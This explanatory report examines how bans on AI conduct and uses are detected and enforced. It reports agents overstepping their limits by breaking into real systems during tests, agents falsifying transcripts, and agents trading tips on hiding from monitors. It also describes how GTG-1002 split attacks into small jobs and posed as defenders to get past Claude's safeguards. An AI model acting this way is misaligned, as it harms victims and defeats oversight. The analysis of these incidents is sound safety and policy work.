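An agent's conduct may also depend on whether it believes its surroundings are real. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. Three models then reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

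- Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and did not stop in any of them.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing that everything was staged.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack, though it had already broken in.

Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Still, they make simulated tests hard to interpret. An agent that attacks a dummy network may not attack a real one, and an agent that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave badly later.

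Some of these differences can make real use safer than the test, because evaluators often switch off safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked the conduct, and OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that the guardrails on its commercial systems would have recognized the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both claims are plausible, but they are hypothetical and come from the companies concerned. The test results therefore can't be used as the rate for ordinary customers, which could be higher or lower.

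### Proof instead of sampling

A formal proof would avoid the problem of sampling because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. The World Economic Forum paper calls it the gold standard for establishing properties of software. The prover precisely describes the program and the forbidden state, then shows by logic that no permitted input can put the program in that state. For example, an engineer might prove that an ordinary program never writes outside its assigned memory.

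A ban on break-ins is harder to put in this form. Whether entering a computer counts as a break-in depends on who owns it and what the owner has agreed to, and a description of the model alone doesn't include those facts. Anthropic's models used the same kinds of attack that their exercise called for, but these were violations because the computers belonged to strangers.

The OECD.AI post proposes a way to make such rules precise. Policymakers would specify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use case studies to narrow the gray area between them. According to the post, this should be easier for self-copying, which involves identifiable actions, than for "power-seeking", which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary search for resources.

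The paper gives two reasons why developers of current large language models probably couldn't prove compliance even if the banned behavior were perfectly defined. The first is that nobody can trace why such a model produces a given output well enough to make a confident numerical claim about all its outputs. The second, more damaging reason is that such an analysis, if it were possible, would probably show that the model will violate the ban, because these models learn by imitating people, and people do many of the things that the bans forbid.

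Developers could offer a safety case instead, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The Forum paper takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and lists the safety case among the things a regulator might require for certification. It can combine test results, design features and monitoring, so it asks for less than a full proof. A safety case for a ban on break-ins could rest on any of these claims:

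- the system lacks the skill to break in
- its surroundings would stop it
- it reliably declines to do so

The first claim would suit a very weak system, but it stops holding at a lower level of capability than the thresholds in company frameworks might suggest. Claude got into the real organizations with basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and exploited no complex flaws. A model far below the level that its developer classes as dangerous can therefore still be able to violate this ban.

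The second claim depends on whether the surroundings match their description. OpenAI designed its test environment to isolate the agents, but they reached the internet. Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed that certain machines were offline. A flawless proof about the system as described would not have helped in that case.

The evidence for the third claim would come mostly from tests, which are subject to the limits of the rule of three. Anthropic's models had their usual safety training during the incidents, but the separate filters and monitoring were off.

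A developer can strengthen the argument by combining barriers. If three barriers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail in only one attempt in a million. The assumption of independence is again the weak point, because one mistake can disable several barriers at once. OpenAI's lesson from July is that controls must be independent of one another and that none should be assumed fully robust. The Forum authors also want built-in safeguards that can stop a violation if the safety case is wrong.

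A safety case also covers only the use and setting it describes. A safety case for a commercial product would not have applied to OpenAI's or Anthropic's cyber tests, where the models ran with fewer safeguards.

The OECD.AI proposal would require safety cases, even though its authors doubt that present developers can supply them. They compare AI with nuclear power, where an operator must show that a reactor has an extremely low probability of failure before starting it, even if the operator doesn't yet know how to build one that safe. AI developers who can't meet the standard would have to find designs that can be verified.

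The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't supply a method of proof. If no method exists, a ban with this requirement would keep today's language models off the market for any use it covers. The authors accept that consequence because they think the necessary level of safety depends on what humanity needs, not on what developers can achieve. Their argument is strongest for violations that could end human control, and much weaker for an office assistant that might guess a colleague's password, where a fine and a repair would deal with most of the damage.

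### Misconduct that testers found before release

Frequent misconduct is easier to catch. For example, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a simulated AISI test in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off during the test.

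If the behavior occurs in 29.2% of runs, ten independent runs would have about a 97% chance of revealing it at least once. At a rate of 6.3%, ten runs would have a 48% chance, and a tester would need 47 runs to reach 95%. A government institute could easily do either number of runs, but a behavior that occurs in one run out of 20,000 would be harder to find.

The percentages count completed attacks, so a weaker model might attempt as many as a stronger one but finish fewer. Astra was the more capable of the two models, and part of its higher figure may reflect skill rather than willingness.

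The testers saw the forbidden act before it reached any real victim, which the ordering of capability, behavior and use would not predict for a behavior ban. But AISI reported the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so outsiders who relied on the published account would have learned of it too late to object.

Findings about conduct can also affect a release, as they reportedly did with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. Reuters was relaying a Wall Street Journal report, so this is weaker evidence than a published evaluation, but it is the best example of a company holding back a model because of how it acted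 rather than what it could do.

Developers can also look for misconduct during training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed training records for the model mainly responsible, using automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It found that unauthorized communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their environment had both become more common as training went on. If OpenAI had run those monitors during training, it might have had a warning before July. But its researchers had tuned the monitors to behavior they already knew about from the investigation, so the result probably overstates what the monitors would have caught in May or June.

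### When people learned of the 2026 incidents

The cases below are useful because they involve conduct that a ban on break-ins or deception would cover, and because several have dated records. No treaty forbids such acts, so the cases are not breaches of an international ban, but national law may still apply. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australia's cybercrime law prohibits computer intrusions and that a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offense.

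OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code collections. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did this mainly to learn how their test was scored.

An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into an Australian government Medicare statistics site and read public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

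Anthropic's cases involved three organizations. In the most serious, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the package registry's security system removed it. The internal research model broke into one company's application.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. It attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

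**Google's Gemini test.** Google confirmed in September an incident that dated from a test in May.

In the table, the operator is the organization that was running the agents, and a blank cell is an unknown date.

| Case | Act | Operator knew | Victim or government told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | 30 July |
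| Google's Gemini test | May | | | September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| AISI's 19 actions | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before 4 August | 4 August |

The time from the act to the operator's discovery ranged from at most three days for AISI to at least 85 days for Anthropic's earliest case. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the first intrusion at Hugging Face and 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion. A behavior ban may be breached in seconds, but the operator may not notice until days or months after the act first occurs.

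Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own agents' involvement only after an alert on 19 July about their activity inside OpenAI's systems.

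In the Medicare case, the time OpenAI took to discover the intrusion was only part of the delay. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the day OpenAI found the intrusion, and the company then took 30 days to tell the Australian government. ITPro reports that OpenAI explained this delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on papers tabled in parliament, OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

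Those dates give two detection lags because two organizations could respond, each in a different way. OpenAI could start restraining its agents on 11 August. Services Australia, which runs the portal, could not repair a flaw it didn't know about, and until mid-September someone else might have found the same way in.

An announcement can draw attackers to an unrepaired system, which is a reason to delay publication. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's framework for disclosing misconduct puts cases affecting third parties on what the company calls a "Slow Track". But the risk of drawing attackers is a reason to tell the victim privately and early, and doesn't justify leaving them uninformed for a month.

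AISI's lag was short because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI says this was general security monitoring, and that a live monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner. Anthropic likewise says real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped. Live monitoring can prevent the first forbidden act only if it blocks actions before they take effect, but even without blocking, it can keep the behavior from continuing for several days.

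### Smaller acts before the large one

The attack on Hugging Face was not the first misconduct by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's technical report dates the earlier events:

- On 8 May an agent stuck on a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet without permission and failed.
- On 13 May another agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a file.
- By 26 May agents had gained unauthorized internet access, and an internal team saw some of this activity at around that time.
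- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the cyber evaluation and advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew of, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents had internet access again on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's production systems three days later.

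How early a regulator could have stepped in depends on the wording of the ban. Using someone else's token on 13 May, 59 days before the main intrusion, would arguably have breached a rule against any unauthorized access. A rule that covered only serious losses, as the Beijing statement does for cyberattacks, might not have applied even in July. Strict wording creates more minor breaches to investigate, but they are often the only warning before a major one.

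The warning also has to reach somebody who understands it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message exchange or its significance, although an internal team had seen part of it in May. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Those signals were harder to pick out from a very large number of runs at the time, but the delay after 26 May was largely a failure to pass on and interpret information that OpenAI already had.

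All the dated acts took place during tests or internal research, so a check "before release" can come after the behavior has already occurred. A check at the point of sale would have been too late for Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for sale. To come before the behavior first occurs, a check has to happen before the developer gives an agent access to anything connected to the outside world.

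### Cases that nobody has found

The table contains only incidents that somebody noticed, confirmed and made public. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion, so they might never have known about it without Anthropic's review. Anthropic began that review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own review, which Information Age says covered billions of test and training runs.

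The lag for an undiscovered act grows every day but appears in no table, so the known cases probably make detection look faster than it is. But some of the long lags mostly reflect when a company started looking. If Anthropic had reviewed its records every month, it could have found the April cases in May.

In another case, Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers traced more than 15,000 edits on a little-used German programming wiki to AI agents, which had used the wiki for about two months to trade tips on cheating and on hiding their behavior from human monitors. The wiki's moderators were already deleting pages in June. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* (2026). Anyone could edit the wiki, so a ban on break-ins might not have covered the agents' edits, but a ban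 on covert communication between agents could have.

Even a careful review can miss things. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. There was also far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they had to leave much of it to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither California's law on advanced AI nor the European Union's AI Act requires developers to report near misses, according to a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues. A failed attempt like the one on the public software project could therefore go unreported if a private developer were running the test. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

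## When does the breach of a use ban come to light?

A customer can breach a use ban even when the AI system does exactly what they ask, because the breach lies in the customer's purpose. In the incidents of 2026, by contrast, agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them. The first trace of a banned use is often a record on the AI provider's servers that looks like ordinary work. Other observers usually learn of the use only once it affects someone. Lawmakers can make earlier detection possible by also banning a preceding step, such as selling a system made for the forbidden purpose.

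### Why a forbidden use looks like ordinary work

A security consultant asks an AI system to scan a company's network, list the services that outsiders can reach and test them for known flaws. A thief can send an identical request. Only the consultant has the owner's permission, but that permission isn't part of the request, and either of them can claim to have it.

Other use bans depend on the setting. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) lists several in the EU's AI Act, including a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Under that ban, a supermarket may not use such software to read its cashiers' moods, although it may be allowed to use it on customers, subject to other rules. One camera above a till can film both. Testing the software in a laboratory would not reveal a breach, so an inspector would have to visit the shop to see whose faces it analyzed.

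A provider can still learn something from a long series of requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each task in a series is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a lawful tester. By Bayes' rule, each task multiplies the odds that the account is an attacker's by 1.5. After n tasks, the odds are about

1.5ⁿ / 10,000

An attacker becomes the more likely explanation after 23 tasks, since 1.5²³ is about 11,200. But if the attacker spreads those tasks evenly over five accounts, each account has at most five, and the odds that any given account belongs to an attacker stay below 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that each task is independent evidence, which isn't true of real tasks. Still, it shows why a provider may recognize a forbidden use only when it is well under way.

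### What each observer can see

| Observer | What it can see | Earliest likely moment | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Requests, answers and account details | While the user is still preparing | The user's purpose, and work done with other models |
| Victim | Effects on its own computers, money or reputation | When the use reaches it | The role of AI, and other victims |
| Regulator | Products on sale, complaints, and records it demands | When a product goes on sale, or after a complaint | Private uses that nobody reports |
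| Foreign state | Attacks on its own networks, intelligence, and tips from companies | Anywhere from preparation to long after the harm | Secret uses inside another country |

The provider has the best chance of seeing a forbidden use before it harms anyone, but only while the model runs on the provider's servers. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, the developer receives no logs. A user can also divide the work among several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it.

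Victims see the result but often can't tell what caused it. A company may find an intruder in its network without knowing that an AI agent carried out most of the intrusion. If an agency denies someone a benefit because of a banned social score, that person may never learn that the score existed.

Regulators depend heavily on what others tell them. Schwab and colleagues note that India's cyber authority lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported within six hours. Even with such a short deadline, nobody can report an intrusion before noticing it. Many small events can also go unreported even when they add up to something serious. A comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite found that neither California's law on advanced AI nor the EU's AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Financial regulators already require the firms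 they supervise to group incidents together to find common causes.

When the breach harms a foreign state, that state can examine its own computers for evidence. Other states have much less evidence when a government uses AI against its own population or inside its own armed forces.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows what a provider can see and how late it may see it. The report describes GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

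The group's software broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

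Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025. According to the report, the role-play hid the group long enough for it to launch its campaign, but the sustained attack eventually led to its detection. The activity also peaked at several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. Such signals are useful, but they appear only after an attack has begun.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

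Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers had Claude steal login details, search through private databases and sort what it found by intelligence value. In the report's example of a database theft, Claude also created a hidden account so the attackers could return. Some evidence suggested the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. The report doesn't date these steps, so some of them may have happened during the ten-day investigation.

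The report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate the detection lag, though some sessions continued across several days. The lag ended in September, when Anthropic noticed the activity. Anthropic told the public about two months later, on 13 November.

The report does show how quickly the group could attack a single target. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to map a target, find a flaw and get in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan. In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If both were done back to back on the same target, the attack would take about 3 to 10½ hours.

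The response window, the time in which detection can still prevent the main loss, was therefore probably only hours for a single organization, but it was longer for the whole campaign. A provider that checked its logs once a day might miss the first theft but still protect most of the other targets.

All of this comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and covers only what they did with Claude. Anthropic didn't report whether any victim had already spotted the intruders. Claude's output also included false claims of success, such as having obtained passwords that didn't work, so a provider can't simply count the successes recorded in its logs. Anthropic said afterwards that it had improved its filters for cyberattacks and was prototyping systems that would give earlier warning.

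### Who is supposed to notice

Most of the official prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues examined don't make anyone responsible for looking for misuse, though a provider may do so because of its own rules. Their survey of twenty jurisdictions covered laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to 30 July 2026. It left out the United States and China, and also defense and national security, where many of the rules are secret.

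The survey found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 (71%) target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

About half of the use prohibitions are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. About half of the use prohibitions also name some way of detecting a breach, compared with two fifths of the capability prohibitions. This difference in detection is small, and because there are only 24 capability prohibitions, different wording in a few texts could remove it. Capability bans allow earlier detection in principle, but in these jurisdictions they are mostly advice. Ten of the 24 are in the United Arab Emirates.

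Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% don't specify who would notice a breach. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated organization to monitor itself, and 30% mention monitoring without clearly naming who must do it. Only 14%, or about 8 prohibitions, name someone else, such as the police in Taiwan or an election official in Singapore.

The most strictly worded bans often include the least provision for detection. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way of finding a breach. Many of these are in criminal laws, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, or in ethics charters, which rely on public pressure. Conditional bans are more often part of a regulatory system that already has supervisors.

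An agency may look for breaches even if no clause requires it to, or ignore a clause that does. The team chose the jurisdictions deliberately and made one record for each section of a document, so the counts depend partly on how lawmakers divided their texts. Still, a complaint-based system can't start until someone knows there is something to complain about, and the survey found few provisions that assign an outsider to look for breaches.

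### Banning the product as well as the use

A legislature can avoid some of this delay by banning an earlier and more visible act. Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the EU's prohibited AI practices, bans placing certain systems on the market and putting them into service, as well as using them (European Commission, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). A company can then be in breach on the day it offers such a system, before anyone has used it.

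The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the newest bans to Article 5 of the act in July, and they took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Lawmakers acted after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, briefly produced sexualized images of real people.

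Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions, which differ for the companies that provide a system and for those that use it. A provider breaches the ban in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

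A deployer, meaning a person or organization that uses the system, breaches the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. This part is an ordinary use ban, so proving a breach requires proving intent, which is difficult.

A provider's breach, by contrast, can be visible in its marketing, as when an app advertises itself as a way to undress people in photographs. A tester could check the safeguards of a general image generator by trying to make a banned kind of picture from photographs of adult volunteers, which is close to testing for a capability. Testing for child abuse imagery is harder, because making it even for a test may be a crime.

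Under the second condition, lawyers will have to settle how often a result must recur before it is "reproducible" and which safeguards are "adequate". Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027.

The same two conditions help show what a product ban could have done about GTG-1002. According to the Commission's report, one member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough but marked the issue for further monitoring. A ban based on intended purpose would catch a product sold for attacks but miss a general coding agent like the one the group used. A ban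 based on foreseeable results might cover that agent, but a court would then have to decide whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, given that the attackers got past them by lying about who they were.

### What has happened under Article 5 so far

The older bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Commission's report, the rules for enforcing them apply from 2 August 2026, which would leave 18 months when the practices were illegal but regulators lacked their full powers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives an earlier date, August 2025, for enforcement by national authorities. Many countries weren't ready by then. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March 2026, out of 27 member states.

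European regulators now have substantial enforcement powers. Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents and access general-purpose models to evaluate them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Draft rules also make some allowance for late discovery. They would give the Commission's AI Office five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026).

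On 2 December the Commission first turned to a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether such apps were available on their services and what the companies were doing to stop the apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission had already applied other digital laws to generative AI, opening a formal investigation in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

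Nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible on the first day of the ban, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico article, reports this count. It also reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that were due in August 2025, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

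One day is too short to judge a law, but the count shows that a product ban can make detection easy without making the response quick. Anyone with a browser could find those websites, but a country without a regulator may have to rely on the AI Office, the courts or the platforms to act. An official at the human rights organization Witness wants oversight to extend to app stores, platforms and payment services, which could cut off a product even when its maker is hard to reach.

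Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the approach by arguing that removing content after the damage is done is far from enough (Sky TG24, *Deepfake sessuali e AI*, 2026). The ban could protect people from becoming victims later, but it came too late for those in the images that prompted it. Product bans often follow harm. Randolph and Rotenberg recall that American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988, after the game had caused several deaths.

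### From the Geneva Protocol to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war, but it didn't stop states from developing, making or storing them. Many states also reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The protocol provided no inspectors. A government could stockpile nerve gas and remain in compliance until its forces used it.

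Detection came after people had been exposed, and it didn't always stop the attacks. UN specialists who visited Iran in March 1984 found evidence of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun, but Iraq kept using chemical weapons against Iran until the war ended in 1988.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of chemical weapons as well as their use. A breach can therefore begin years before an attack, at a factory or warehouse where someone may find it. Members must declare and destroy their stockpiles, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

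Syria shows the limits of this approach. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968 but had not joined the newer Chemical Weapons Convention, so its stockpile breached neither treaty. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the chemicals due for removal left the country in June 2014.

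The attacks continued after Syria joined. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. In January 2023 OPCW investigators attributed an April 2018 chlorine attack on Douma to the Syrian air force. The government denied responsibility for both. News of the deaths spread almost at once, but the official findings of responsibility took more than six months for Khan Shaykhun and almost five years for Douma. Investigators may need a long time to establish who broke a ban, even when the harm is obvious.

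The convention's early checks failed partly because inspectors, who kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, couldn't search the whole country during a war. Members may demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but none requested one in Syria. Chlorine presented a different problem, because any country may keep it for waterworks and factories. The convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. Inspectors looking at a tank of chlorine must therefore judge what its owner means to do with it, much as an AI provider must judge the intent behind a request to scan a network.

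### The cost to lawful users

The wider a ban becomes, the more lawful activity it affects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies that have never made a weapon must declare their work with certain substances and admit inspectors. One is thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas but is also used in some inks. The convention also lists saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, among the most dangerous chemicals, though laboratories use tiny amounts of it in diagnostic tests. Countries originally had to give 30 days' notice before sending any of it abroad, but in 1999 members dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to five milligrams.

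The EU's new bans may also burden people who do nothing wrong. An image generator usually can't check whether the person in a photograph has agreed to an intimate picture, so a cautious provider may refuse every such request, including from adults who want pictures of themselves. In comments on the draft law compiled by the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. The final text exempts some editing, as long as it doesn't expose more of a person's body or change the nature of a sexual act. Monitoring also affects lawful customers, because a provider that searches its logs for attackers searches their work too.

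Chemical inspectors can compare the amount of a substance at a plant with the amount the plant needs, and ask about the difference. An AI regulator couldn't do this with a model, because a security consultant and a thief each need only one copy. It would have to look instead at who has access to the model and what safeguards come with it.

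## Does punishment after the harm deter?

Punishing a breach can't undo it, but the prospect of punishment may deter the next one. Deterrence works on people and firms who expect to be caught, have enough to lose and can choose whether to commit the breach. Large AI developers meet these conditions for some breaches, but not for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. An AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative doesn't meet them either, because it has no money to lose.

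### When a penalty outweighs the gain

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offense as a choice like any other. People commit it if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Suppose a breach would gain a firm g, the chance of punishment is p, and the punishment would cost the firm f. A firm that cares only about its average result will obey the ban when

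p × f > g

The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for prohibited practices at 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. If the firm sees a 10% chance of paying the full amount, its expected penalty is €70 million, so the fine deters it only from breaches that would earn it less than that. Confiscating the gain as well would raise this limit only to about €78 million, since the firm would still keep the gain nine times out of ten.

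The limit is much lower for small and medium-sized companies, because the act applies the lower of the two amounts to them. A company with a turnover of €10 million that makes an app for undressing people in photographs would risk a fine of at most €700,000. At a 10% chance of punishment, that fine would deter the company only if it expected to gain less than €70,000.

To deter the larger firm from a breach worth €500 million at the same 10% chance, a regulator would need a fine of more than €5 billion, half the firm's annual turnover. If the fine stayed at €700 million, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 71%.

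Delay weakens the penalty further. If the firm can earn 10% a year on its money, a €700 million fine due in five years costs it about €435 million today, and the limit falls from €70 million to about €43 million. Other consequences can strengthen the penalty, since an order to withdraw a product or the loss of customers who no longer trust the firm may cost more than the fine.

In Becker's model, catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of punishment and doubling the fine saves money on investigations without changing deterrence. The cheapest policy would then be to catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them. If that held for AI bans, poor detection would matter little, because larger fines could make up for it.

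### Certainty, severity and speed

Research on crime gives little support for replacing detection with harsher penalties. In *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from his 2013 review of this research that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18, but researchers who followed individual criminal records found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect either. California's "three strikes" law did deter crime. People with two qualifying convictions, who faced a far longer sentence for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, although the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

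Becker knew of the belief that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which in his model implies that offenders enjoy risk. Nagin's alternative explanation is that someone who is arrested can lose friends, a job and a reputation whatever the court decides. The same could be true of a company, since its customers may react to news of a breach long before a regulator sets a fine.

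Nagin also distinguishes two ways police deter crime. They can catch offenders afterwards, or their presence can discourage people from offending at all. He considers presence the main source of deterrence and finds little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime areas, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Live monitoring of an AI model's users resembles these patrols, while an investigation that starts months after an intrusion resembles detective work, for which the evidence of deterrence is weaker.

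The speed of punishment has received much less study. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, tested its effect using speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. Administrative problems had delayed some speeding tickets by up to three months, and they later had the town's software send other tickets quickly or slowly at random. Receiving a ticket cut a driver's likelihood of speeding by 34% to 44%. Late tickets worked as well as prompt ones, though most of the economists and criminologists they surveyed had predicted otherwise. But sending tickets after four weeks or more reduced the share of fines paid on time by 7% to 9%.

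Still, drivers slowed down only once they received a ticket, so a late ticket delayed the change in their driving. A firm that doesn't know a regulator has noticed its breach may likewise continue until the regulator contacts it. The Czech delays were also short compared with corporate investigations, so the experiment doesn't show that a fine five years later would work as well as one next month. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which deterrence did not simply weaken as delay grew. According to Dušek and Traxler, immediate punishment and the most delayed punishment worked equally well.

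### Do firms respond as drivers do?

Finland scales its fines for serious speeding to the driver's income, much as the AI Act scales its maximum fine to turnover. When a driver goes more than 20 km/h over the limit, the fine jumps by about €200 on average, and by about €500 for the quarter of drivers with the highest incomes. Becker's model predicts that many drivers would stay just below that threshold. Kaila (2026) linked police records to tax data in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* and found no clustering of drivers just below it, even among high earners.

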